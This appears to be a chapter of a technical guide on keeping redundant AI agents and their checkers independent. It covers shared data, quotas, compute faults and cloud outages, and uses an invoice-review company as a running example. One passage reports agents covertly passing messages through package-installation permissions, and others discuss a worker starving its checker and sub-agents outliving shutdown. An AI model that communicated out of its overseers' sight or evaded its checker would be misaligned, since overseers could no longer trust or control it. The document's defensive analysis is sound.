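| One instance of the service per run | Joint stoppages, visible writes and exchange | Every instance loads the same bad data or has the same flaw | More services to start, update and watch |
| Read-only access | Deliberate changes to what others read | Outages, wrong data, and traces in logs or caches | Agents need another place for their results |
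| Fixed snapshot | Changes made after the copy | Errors already in the copy | Stale data and storage |
| Second data source | Agreement on one wrong record | Both sources take data from the same place | Upkeep, and disagreements to resolve |

Each run would get its own instance of the package service, loaded with approved packages and deleted afterwards. Agents would then have no common service on which to leave messages, and nothing would remain for the next run to find. The deletion is necessary because an operator who reuses one instance for successive runs still lets earlier runs influence later ones.

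Worktrees provide part of this separation for programming agents. *AblateCell* (2026), a system for testing changes to biological models, uses them because they are quicker to create than full copies of a repository. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents in separate worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times faster than the estimate for one agent working through the same branches in turn.

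That gain depends on the branches being separate pieces of work. In Geng and Neubig's experiment, the agents had to merge their results into one product. On the research papers, the team took 15% longer than a single agent and cost about twice as much. On the libraries, it took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. Most of the extra cost probably came from running and coordinating more agents rather than from the worktrees.

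*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that all worktrees of a repository share its version-control directory and the project's plugins. In most setups, if the operator allows a command to run without asking again in one worktree, that permission applies in the others too. If a worker and its checker use two worktrees of one repository, an operator who approves a command for the worker may unintentionally relax the checker's restrictions.

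Setting up this isolation can also fail. The programming assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) normally gives each task its own worktree, but it works directly in the user's directory if it cannot create one, for instance because the directory is not under version control. This fallback suits a user who wants the task finished, but stopping the run is safer when two agents are supposed to be independent.

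Many developers instead separate their agents by dividing the work. In a study of 14 developers, *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that 11 split code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. Two kept agents in separate projects, while another accepted the overlap and resolved conflicts afterwards. A division of tasks works only while the agents keep to it. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that even agents that never touch the same file can produce changes that don't fit together. For example, one agent might change the units a function returns while another writes code that expects the old units.

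Read-only access may not stop agents from passing information to each other. A service may let agents only read records but still log each search, cache each result or list recently opened files. If other agents can see any of these, an agent can leave a message through what it reads. The OpenAI agents left messages using permissions meant for installing packages, so a test with a marker file has to check caches and histories as well as folders.

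A snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood at a set time. The invoice company could let reviewer A read the live supplier database and give B a snapshot from a week earlier. If a fraudster changes a bank number on Tuesday and sends an invoice on Thursday, A finds a match, but B finds a mismatch and holds the invoice. B will also hold invoices from suppliers that really have changed banks that week, and someone must call each one. The company may accept this, because a recent change of bank details deserves a call anyway. But the protection lasts only a week, because the false number then reaches B's snapshot too. Giving both reviewers the same snapshot would protect them from changes during a review, but they would still share every error in it.

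A second source of data is a more lasting safeguard. B could check the bank number against a register that staff compile from signed contracts, without using the main database, and confirm by telephone. A second server in front of the same database would protect against a server outage but not a wrong entry. An automatic replica of the database would not protect against a wrong entry either, because it would copy the false number within seconds.

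The earlier estimate for two separate servers was 24 joint misses per 10,000 wrong invoices, compared with 53 for one server. That estimate was based on independent errors in the two servers. If a third of the record errors instead enter both, perhaps because one clerk copies a bank number from the same forged letter into each, the rate rises to about 34. To lower it, the company would need a different person to confirm the number by a different route, which takes staff time. The company could limit this work to bank numbers, where an error sends the whole payment to the wrong account, and let both reviewers use one price list.

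None of these measures removes an error that has already spread. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. When the invoice company corrects a bank number, it also has to remove the old number from the reviewers' notes and summaries and repeat every review that relied on the old number. It can find those reviews only if the reviewers recorded which version of the supplier's entry they used each time.

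### Where agents should share

Agents that collaborate need common information. A purchasing agent and a warehouse agent with separate stock records would soon order too much or too little. OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, and its report does not treat communication between agents as a fault in itself. The problem in July was that agents with supposedly independent tasks communicated through a channel OpenAI had not provided for that purpose.

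In the experiment by Geng and Neubig, the agents in successful teams started from a shared main version of the project, and the manager merged finished work back into it. Each agent worked in its own worktree and tested its changes before submitting them. If the changes conflicted with another agent's, the agent fetched the latest main version and resolved the conflict. Agents could therefore build on each other's finished work without disturbing work in progress.

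Two reviewers can follow the same order. A and B each record a verdict and their reasons where the other cannot see them, and the payment program makes both records visible once both are complete. The reviewers can then discuss a disagreement, but the company should keep the original verdicts. If it kept only the final ones, it could not tell two separate approvals from one approval that the other reviewer copied, and its estimate of β would be wrong.

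The company can keep one supplier database for ordering, accounting and reviewer A, and give reviewer B a separate source only for bank numbers. Both reviewers still rely on the same price list, so the company's written statement of the group's protection should claim less for prices. The reviewers independently check whether an invoice follows the list, but neither checks whether the list is right.

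## Shared compute, quotas and providers

The invoice company's reviewers now have separate accounts and separate sources for bank numbers, but each still needs a model to respond to its requests. A diagram with two agents doesn't show how many sets of processors they use. Yang and colleagues, for example, count agents as separate participants even when they share one model backend. The company therefore has to trace a request from each reviewer as far toward the processors as it can.

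A request from reviewer A reaches the company's gateway, which forwards it to provider 1. The provider counts it against the company's quota and sends it to one of many servers. Serving software there groups it with other requests that arrive at about the same time and runs the model on the whole batch at once. One copy of a large model can occupy many processors. Claude models are spread over tens of chips or more, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The processors sit in a data centre, and cloud companies group neighbouring data centres into regions.

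| Layer | Event that can reach several agents | Agents exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | It crashes or reaches its own limit | All that send requests through it |
| Quota | One agent uses it up | All that draw on the same allowance |
| Serving software | A faulty update stops the model or changes its answers | All whose requests reach the updated servers |
| Processor | A chip fails or its memory alters a number | All whose requests reach that copy of the model |
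| Data centre | Power or cooling fails | All whose providers have servers there |
| Cloud region | A basic service fails, such as the one that finds other services by name | All that depend on the region, including some that run elsewhere |

Reviewer B's requests go straight to provider 2, so the reviewers share neither the gateway nor a quota. They may still share a data centre or a region, depending on where the two providers run their servers.

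### Quotas and busy pools

Providers often apply one quota to the whole organisation, so two agents with separate keys may still share it. At the invoice company, an ordering agent with an unrelated task could stop reviewer A by using up the quota. Yang and colleagues list resource budgets among the kinds of authority an agent can hold, along with credentials and tool permissions. An agent that can start sub-agents can use up the other agents' quota without breaking any access rule.

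An agent can also use more quota without doing more work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that the company introduced on 26 March 2026 and fixed on 10 April. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, but it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn. This made the model forgetful and caused requests to miss the provider's cache, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. Anthropic believes the cache misses are why some users reported usage limits running out faster than expected. The bug did not affect the API, so a checker that called the API directly would have avoided it, even if the agent it was checking ran in Claude Code.

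Other customers can slow an agent down when they share its pool. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average response time is

S / (1 − u)

where S is the processing time of an average request and u is the fraction of the time the server is busy. The share of requests that take longer than a time-out of t seconds is e^(−(1 − u)t/S). The table applies these formulas to requests that take 3 seconds to process.

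| Server busy | Average response time | Requests that take over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 seconds | 0.7% |
| 80% | 15 seconds | 14% |
| 95% | 60 seconds | 61% |

Real pools process many requests in parallel and can run at a higher load before they slow down, but response times still rise steeply near full capacity.

Suppose both reviewers used one such pool, which is 95% busy for a tenth of the time and 50% busy otherwise. Each reviewer would time out on 6.7% of invoices. Because the time-outs cluster in the busy periods, both would time out on 3.7% of invoices, about eight times the roughly 0.45% expected if the time-outs were independent. The cause is the same as with the hard-to-judge invoices, except that here the difficulty varies by hour rather than by invoice.

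### The checker that runs out of time

A worker can stop its own checker by using up a resource they share. For example, the company's two agents for bank details, one that proposes changes and one that approves them, might share a quota of 1,000 requests an hour. If each change takes 8 requests to propose and 2 to check, a normal load of 60 changes an hour uses 600 requests. Then two banks merge, many suppliers get new account numbers, and 150 changes arrive in an hour. If the proposing agent gets its requests in first, it uses the entire quota on 125 proposals, and the approving agent times out on all of them.

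If the software counts a time-out as approval, 125 changes take effect unchecked. Developers might choose this rule so that a slow checker doesn't hold up the work, and it could look harmless for months because time-outs are rare at normal loads. Suppose the approving agent misses 10% of bad changes, and 5% of all changes arrive in overloaded hours. Bad changes then pass at a rate of 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 14.5%. That average assumes bad changes arrive at random. A fraudster could get a false account number approved by submitting it with hundreds of ordinary requests to create an overload.

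Counting a time-out as a rejection blocks the false number but also genuine changes, so the company would keep paying those suppliers at their old accounts. It is better to leave the change pending until the checker answers or a person decides. People have limited capacity too. At five minutes each, 125 changes would take over ten hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene as a failure mode.

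The company can prevent most of this by reserving 200 of the 1,000 requests for the approving agent. The two agents then propose and check 100 changes in the hour, and the other 50 wait. The reservation doesn't reduce the number of changes finished in the busy hour, because each takes ten requests and the quota never covered more than 100. The drawback is that the proposing agent can't use the reserved requests when there is nothing to approve. The gateway has to enforce the reservation, because instructing an agent to leave some quota for others doesn't isolate them from its use.

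A time-out rule also has to cover bad answers. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on its October 2025 outage, describes a case where a bypass did not. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses, so the bypass did not work and the site turned away legitimate users for almost three hours. If the approving agent's reply is cut short or unreadable, the company's software should also treat the change as unchecked. A missing answer can also affect a vote, as the lost call did in the hazard-code study.

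### Retry storms

In a retry storm, repeated requests keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone. Suppose agents send 80 new requests a minute to a pool that can process 100. If an agent gets no answer within two minutes, it resends the request, up to three times. If the pool stops for ten minutes, 2,240 requests are waiting when it returns, most of them repeats.

If the pool processes the queue in order, a request waits more than 22 minutes, and by then the agent has given up on it. Each new task still produces four requests, for a total of 320 a minute, so the queue grows by 220 a minute. The pool runs at full speed but produces nothing an agent can use, and it will not recover until someone intervenes.

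Retries do this damage only because the pool spends time on requests that agents have abandoned. With no retries, 800 requests would be waiting when the pool came back online, and useful answers would resume after 30 minutes. If the agents limited retries to a tenth of the number of new requests, useful answers would resume after about 55 minutes. If the pool discarded every request more than a minute old, it could produce useful answers almost immediately, even with three retries.

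Retries multiply when several layers make them. Claude Code's 10 retries allow 11 attempts at a request. If a gateway tries each of those three times, one request from the agent can reach the provider 33 times, so it is safer to let only one layer retry. The model itself may also repeat a task, which a retry limit in the client software doesn't control. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of OpenAI's programming agent Codex that found sessions where the model retried tasks with longer and longer time-outs.

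The AWS outage included an overload of this kind. One AWS system manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it must renew using the database DynamoDB. The database failed for just over two and a half hours, and many leases expired. When the database came back at 2:25 am Pacific time, the system had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting the management system's machines, which emptied the queues. The leases were back by 5:28 am, so restoring them took longer than the database failure had lasted.

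### Faults that change answers

Faults in shared compute can also cause errors in several agents without interrupting service. Between August and early September 2025, Anthropic had three such faults in the systems that serve Claude.

The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. It began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

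Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message was likely to go to the same server as the message before it. In the worst hour, an answer and a follow-up asking the model to check it could both have gone to a wrong server close to 16% of the time, compared with about 2.6% (0.16 × 0.16) for two separately routed requests. Starting the check as a new conversation would have avoided most of that added risk.

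The second fault, on 25 August, was a misconfiguration that occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so an operator who used one of these models as the fallback for another would have had little protection. According to a status notice quoted by the developer Simon Willison, apparently about the same fault, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours.

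The third fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the fault with a workaround in December 2024, then exposed it by replacing the workaround with what seemed a better fix. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Because batch size depends on how busy the servers are, agents in one pool could hit a fault like this at the same time of day.

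Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It now plans to test answer quality continuously on live systems.

Customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud were less affected. The second and third faults did not affect those platforms. The first peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Running a worker and its checker on the same model through different platforms would therefore have kept most of these faults from affecting both, though not mistakes in the model itself.

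Differences between processors can have a smaller effect. OpenAI's Codex team tested each type of hardware, found slight performance problems on some older machines, and removed those machines. Tibo also reports a bug in the method for choosing words that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team built a feedback tool that traces a conversation to the hardware it ran on. Customers normally can't do this, so they can't tell whether two agents got bad answers from the same machine.

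Even servers that work correctly can give different answers to the same request, depending on the other requests processed in the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Starting with 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. Serving software uses whichever order is fastest for the current batch size, and the batch size changes with demand.

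The lab asked a Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common one 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 words or fragments, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

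Other requests processed alongside an agent's affect only the rounding in its calculations, and no text passes between them. The Feynman example suggests that many of the resulting differences are harmless. They still matter for testing, because a reviewer that only just catches a planted invoice at a quiet hour might miss it at a busy one. Like different random seeds, these differences can also make two runs of one model look more independent than they are.

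Fixing the order makes tests repeatable but takes more time. In a trial on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds after an improvement. With a fixed order, copies given the same prompt at temperature 0 would also all return the same answer, so a vote among them would have no benefit.

A single memory fault could make two AI reviewers wrong if they share the same copy of a model. If the fault alters one of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its answers, the change affects every request to that copy until the server reloads the model. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors, but an error it misses may leave no trace in the log. If the reviewers used separate copies, it would take two faults to affect both.

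### When a cloud region fails

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours and centred on one region, Northern Virginia. It started in redundant software that managed DNS for DynamoDB, which many other AWS services depend on. DNS translates a service's name into the network addresses of its servers. One program planned which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program applied the plans. AWS describes the three copies, which ran in separate zones of the region, as fully independent, but they all wrote to the same DNS record.

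One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached the main record, another copy had applied a much newer plan, and the slow copy replaced that with its old one. The other copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. That left the record empty, and no program could find the database. None of the three copies could repair the resulting state, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. The race required at least two copies, so the redundancy meant to prevent such a failure contributed to it.

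Several AI services were disrupted when the AWS region failed. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) reports that the companies behind ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity acknowledged disruption. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) also lists Amazon's assistant, Alexa+. DataRobot (2025), a company that hosts AI models for businesses, reported slow performance and intermittent connections. An operator using ChatGPT and Perplexity as backups for each other could have lost both. These accounts cover the ChatGPT chatbot, but OpenAI's API, which agents would use, may have been affected differently.

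Perplexity's records closely match the two phases of the outage. According to Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025), a copy of the company's status report, Perplexity began investigating six minutes after the database failed. That incident lasted about three hours and affected its website and API. Pingoru lists a second incident later the same day, which affected the website for more than five hours. Sayer, writing in Network World, quotes Perplexity attributing its outage to AWS.

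Virtual machines that customers had started before the outage kept working, but attempts to start new ones produced errors for about 14 hours. A standby agent that launches only when the main one fails could therefore have been unavailable. The service that issues temporary credentials also returned errors in two separate periods, so agents with separate identities could have lost access at the same time.

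Using another region would have helped with the database, since customers could still reach copies of their tables elsewhere. But some customers could not sign in to AWS's management site in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region also could not use one type of credential with the data warehouse Redshift, because Redshift relied on the sign-in service in Northern Virginia.

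An automatic safeguard made one part of the AWS outage worse. A system that checks the health of load balancers tested new machines before their network connections were ready and marked them as failed. It removed them from service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and then removed them again. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered automatic failover between zones, which removed more capacity. Engineers restored service by turning off the failover, and AWS plans to limit how much capacity failover can remove. A model gateway that drops a provider after a few failed checks could also remove working providers, so it should always keep at least one in use.

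AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes an earlier outage in the same region, which lasted almost seven hours in July 2024. AWS divides some services into cells to contain faults, but trouble in one internal cell disrupted seven other services. After an outage in December 2021, AWS (2021) explained that one internal network carried its monitoring, part of its DNS and its authorisation services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* covers an earlier database failure that also spread to other services.

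AWS says it publishes such summaries only for failures with a broad and significant impact, so they understate how often customers have trouble. In May 2026, a fault in AWS infrastructure again affected Perplexity's website and API, this time for a small percentage of users. IsDown's *Perplexity Website and API incident* (2026) gives the duration as about four hours in one place and 1.6 hours in another, which shows that figures from status-tracking sites can be rough.

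Products from one provider often fail together. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and Codex all had trouble at once on 25 July 2026. In another outage, OpenAI worked on a fix with what it called a downstream infrastructure provider. BTW Media notes that OpenAI had not named that provider during the outage, so customers could not check whether their fallback also depended on it. After a shorter outage caused by a faulty configuration, OpenAI promised in *Elevated Error Rate on ChatGPT* to split configuration that several services shared.

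An operator can use two providers' status histories to estimate how often they fail together, which reports on single outages can't show. The Next Web counted about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in nine months, or about 18 a month. If each lasted an hour and a second provider had the same record, each provider would have an incident under way about 2.5% of the time. If their incidents were independent, they would overlap for about 27 minutes a month. If a tenth of each provider's incident time came from outages of a cloud service that both used, the overlap would be about 2 hours and 10 minutes a month.

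The one-hour figure is an assumption, and many incidents affect few requests, so the real overlap in service disruption is probably smaller. The important comparison is between the minutes the two incident histories share and the minutes they would be expected to share if the providers failed independently. A large excess suggests a common dependency that neither provider has disclosed.

### Dividing the workers

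An operator that runs its own models can separate agents within a pool by giving each agent particular workers (servers that each hold a copy of the model). Eight workers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. Suppose the operator independently draws a random pair for each of two reviewers, A and B. The six workers outside A's pair form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so B's pair shares at least one worker with A's in the other 13 of the 28 cases, or 46%.

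Random pairs isolate unrelated customers well. If one customer's requests crash both its workers, another customer loses both of its own only if it has the same pair, a 1 in 28 chance. Redundant agents need stronger separation, because a single shared worker that gives wrong answers can mislead both agents. The table assumes that one of the eight workers, chosen at random, is faulty and that each reviewer splits its requests evenly between its two workers.

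| Workers in common | Chance with random pairs | Invoices on which both reviewers use the faulty worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 in 28 | None |
| One | 12 in 28 | 1 in 32 |
| Both | 1 in 28 | 1 in 16 |

Averaged over all possible draws, both reviewers use the faulty worker on 1 invoice in 64. This is the rate expected if the reviewers were independent, since each uses that worker on 1 invoice in 8. But the company draws once and keeps the result, so its rate may be two or four times as high for as long as the assignment lasts. Choosing two pairs with no worker in common reduces the rate to zero at no extra cost.

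If three reviewers are each assigned two of eight workers at random, there is only an 11% chance that no two reviewers share a worker. Eight workers form only four pairs that don't overlap, so a redundancy group can have at most four agents, although unrelated agents can still share those workers. Giving each agent in the group its own pair separates only the individual machines, since the workers may all run the same serving software in the same building.

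### What separation costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity for checkers | A worker using up its checker's share | Idle capacity when there is nothing to check |
| Separate quotas | One agent spending another's allowance | More accounts, and spare allowance that can't move between agents |
| Partitioned pools | Slowdowns and machine faults spreading between agents | Extra capacity if the agents are busy at different times |
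| Limits on retries | An overload that outlasts its cause | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Second provider, in a different cloud and region | Loss of both agents with one provider or region | A second contract, and prompts and tests for another model |

How much extra capacity partitioning requires depends on when the agents are busy. Suppose two agents each need 60 requests a minute at their peak and 20 at other times. If their peaks never coincide, a shared pool of 80 requests a minute is enough, whereas separate pools need 60 each, or 120 in total. If their peaks coincide, a shared pool also needs 120. The invoice reviewers check the same invoices, so their peaks do coincide, and separate pools should require little extra capacity.

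Giving the checker's requests priority wastes less capacity than reserving some for it, because other work can use whatever the checker doesn't need. During its outage, AWS slowed background jobs so that requests with someone waiting for an answer went first. Priority only works if the pool can still serve the checker, and a reservation on the same servers has the same limit.

Before relying on a second provider, the operator has to find out which cloud and region will handle its requests, and where the sign-in and DNS services run. A provider may use several clouds. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude through its own API, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, on three kinds of processor. If the second provider won't say where it runs, the operator should not count it as protection against a regional outage.

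The invoice company also has to reconsider its payment rule, which lets a payment go ahead after one completed review. Suppose each reviewer times out on 6.7% of invoices, as in the busy-pool example. When both reviewers use the same pool, their time-outs mostly coincide, and those payments wait. About 6% of invoices would get a single review, and the joint miss rate would rise from 23 to about 34 per 10,000 wrong invoices. With separate pools and the same time-out rate, the reviewers would more often time out on different invoices. About 12% of invoices would then get a single review, and the joint miss rate would be about 45 per 10,000.

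Separate pools therefore keep payments moving but let more incorrect ones through, unless the company uses the extra time they provide. It reviews invoices several days before they are due, so it can wait for a quieter hour to send each timed-out invoice back to the reviewer that missed it, and accept a single review only on the due date.

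## Operating procedures that keep components separate

The invoice company's reviewers now have separate accounts, model providers and sources for bank numbers, but this separation may not last. Suppose the contract register that reviewer B uses goes down, and the on-call engineer points B at the main supplier database so that payments can continue. If nobody changes the setting back once the register is working again, both reviewers will keep reading the same records, and neither will behave any differently.

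People notice a broken reviewer within the hour, but a new link between reviewers has no symptoms until the part they share fails. Routine work often creates such links. For example, an engineer copies a prompt that worked well for A into B, or the accounts team takes over B when someone in the audit team leaves. If each change has a 2% chance of creating a link that nobody removes, the chance of at least one link after 50 changes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A check after every change that catches nine in ten of these links would reduce it to about 10%.

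### One omission on three engines

The way people do a job can also be the coupling factor. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board and lost the oil from all three engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the loss to the master chip detector, a magnetic probe that collects metal particles from the oil as a warning of wear. Two O-ring seals stop oil from leaking around it. Mechanics replaced the detectors roughly every 22 flight-hours, and their work card told them to fit new seals each time.

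In practice, the mechanics took detectors from a cabinet in the foreman's office, and those always had seals on them. On the night before the flight, the cabinet was empty. One mechanic fetched three detectors from the stock room, which were tagged as serviceable but had no seals. He fitted two by feel, a colleague fitted the third, and neither looked for the seals. They then turned each engine with its starter for about 10 seconds and saw no leak, but Eastern later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to show.

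The crew shut down one engine because of low oil pressure and turned back. Soon the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The captain put the chance of that at "one in millions", so the crew suspected the gauges and asked maintenance staff whether the gauges shared a power source. Maintenance staff confirmed that they did. The crew was right to look for a common cause but wrong to place it in the instruments. The other two engines then stopped, and the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine. They landed with nobody injured.

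Eastern estimated that it had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. It had recorded 12 incidents with detectors or seals in the 20 months before the accident, or roughly one for every 8,000 detectors changed. If these faults had occurred independently in each engine, all three engines would have had one at the same time less than once in 500 billion checks.

Having two mechanics did not make the engines independent, because both men used the same batch of parts, made the same assumption and relied on the same short test. In the relief-valve example, the written procedure was wrong. Here the instruction to fit seals was clear, but an unwritten habit had replaced it and coupled the engines.

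Each of the earlier incidents had stopped at most one engine. Eastern's managers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed individual mechanics, whom Eastern disciplined. The NTSB concluded that managers should have recognized from the number of incidents that there was a problem with the system. Similarly, when single agents in a redundant group repeatedly fail from the same cause, it is a warning to operators that this cause could make the whole group fail.

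Aviation rules now address this risk. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* uses the term "dual maintenance" for work in which someone can repeat an error on redundant systems, such as leaving O-rings off several engines. The Federal Register's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule for flights far from any airport where the aircraft could land, limits this work. With some exceptions, the Code of Federal Regulations forbids airlines to work on two similar critical systems during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make them fail. The FAA describes one mechanic repeating an error, but two mechanics can also make the same error, as happened with flight 855.

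### Changing one reviewer at a time

The equivalent rule for agents is to change one member of the group, wait, and change the next only if the first still works. A bad prompt, model or library then affects only that member.

How long to wait after a change depends on how the change could fail. A crash shows within minutes, but worse judgement takes longer to detect. Suppose a new prompt raises A's miss rate from 2% to 10%. If the company runs 100 planted invoices and reverses the change whenever A misses six or more, it will catch a prompt this bad 94% of the time and reverse a harmless one 1.5% of the time. With 50 invoices and a threshold of four misses, it would catch the bad prompt only 75% of the time. The wait should also include one busy period and outlast any cached sessions, since some faults appear only under heavy use or after those sessions expire.

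Because of the wait, B gets every improvement late and the company has to support two versions for a while. When staff don't follow the rule, the release log shows both reviewers changing within minutes of each other.

Key rotation, the regular replacement of credentials, needs the same spacing. If an engineer creates two 90-day keys on one afternoon, they expire on the same day, even though each reviewer has its own. If the engineer replaces them 45 days apart, a mistake in one replacement stops only one reviewer. Each time, the engineer issues the new key, confirms from the service's log that the reviewer is using it, and then deletes the old one. Cloudflare adopted this check after its failed key change in March 2025. The schedule requires about eight short jobs a year instead of four longer ones. Matching expiry dates, or one scheduled job that renews both keys, are signs that the replacements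 are no longer spaced apart.

Spacing gives people time to notice a mistake, but the same person may overlook it twice. The company should therefore have different people maintain the two reviewers through different release pipelines. This also limits what an attacker can do with one engineer's stolen account. As flight 855 showed, a second person adds little if they start from the first person's parts and assumptions. The audit team should write B's prompt from the company's payment rules, without copying A's, and choose its own planted invoices to test B.

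A second team is the most expensive of these measures, and a small company may not have one. Such a company could let one engineer change both reviewers, but on different days and with someone else checking each change. Signs that the separation is being neglected are that the same person approves every release, or that the two prompts grow more alike over the months.

### Emergency access, drills and repeat tests

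Engineers need an emergency account for when the usual login fails, but a single account with power over both reviewers would restore the link that separate identities removed. The company should have one emergency account for each reviewer, outside the normal token issuer, with an alert whenever someone uses it. The log should go to a system that the emergency user can't alter. Someone else should review each use the next day and reverse any temporary change, such as the database setting that B kept after the Friday outage.

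Emergency accounts attract attackers because they are powerful and rarely used, so their credentials need secure storage and occasional testing. The procedure has failed if engineers use these accounts for routine work or if nobody knows which temporary changes are still in effect.

A separation test shows whether B can work without A, and a revocation drill shows whether the staff on duty can remove A. Staff who have never done this may hesitate in a real incident. During a normal working day, someone who did not write the instructions revokes A's access, times how long the services keep accepting A's requests, checks that B is still placing holds, and then restores A.

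The drill should interrupt a task in progress and include any sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them stops. It advises passing the shutdown signal to them and giving them a time limit in case the signal never arrives. It also says that withdrawing a permission mid-task must interrupt the agent, so checking permissions only at the start is not enough.

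During the drill, each invoice gets only one review, so the miss rate is 2% instead of 0.23%. One hour of this in a 160-hour working month raises the average from 23 to about 24 misses per 10,000 wrong invoices, and A can review the affected invoices afterwards. A company that skips the drills won't know what revoking A's access would break until it has to do so during an incident.

The company has to repeat the inventory after every change of model, tool or permission, along with any separation tests the change could affect. It should use planted invoices to test a new model, false data to test a new tool and a marker file to test a new permission. An inventory older than the latest change to either reviewer is a clear sign that the company has neglected this procedure. Suppliers make changes without telling their customers, so the company needs to repeat the inventory and all the tests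 on a regular schedule too, perhaps every quarter. Most of the cost is staff time and model use.

Temporary arrangements count as changes too. Google Cloud (2026) reports that one of a London data centre's two power feeds was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut the other on 20 October 2026. Two redundant controllers should then have started the generators, but both ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. The batteries ran out, the data centre lost power, and the main disruption took just over six hours to resolve.

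The controllers' fault mattered only when a feed was disconnected but still live, so a test with both feeds connected could have missed it. Problems that staff found in a generator test six days earlier had led to the repairs. In response, Google had its London staff practise a revised emergency procedure twice per shift and froze planned maintenance at similar sites.

### Two configurations that spread everywhere

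Large cloud companies already release software in stages, but two outages in 2025 show that the data the software reads can escape this control.

The first incident was at Google Cloud on 12 June. Ventrata, a customer, published a copy of Google's report on it. On 29 May, Google had added new checks to Service Control, which enforces quotas and other policies. Google released the code region by region, but this didn't reveal the fault because no policy yet triggered the faulty part. The code didn't handle errors properly and had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn on the new checks gradually.

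Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. According to Google's report, as quoted in Willison (2025), the policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in all of them. A backup agent in another region might not have helped, as with GitHub's credential problem in March 2026.

Google would have limited this outage if it had changed policies one region at a time, as it did with code. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, so waiting, say, 15 minutes after the first region would probably have confined the crash to that region. But regions would briefly enforce different quotas, which a company with global quotas has some reason to avoid.

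The second outage happened at Cloudflare on 18 November. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its network uses a file of traits to tell bots from people, and sends a new version to every machine every few minutes. Engineers were gradually changing permissions on the database that produces the file. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the 200 traits that the traffic software could load. The software crashed on many machines, and traffic took about three hours to return largely to normal.

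The database change was made gradually, but a new file went to the whole network every five minutes. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This made the engineers suspect an attack, as did the failure of a status page that ran entirely outside Cloudflare's systems. They had briefly suspected a link between two unrelated failures, whereas the crew of flight 855 had thought it almost impossible for all three engines to run out of oil at once.

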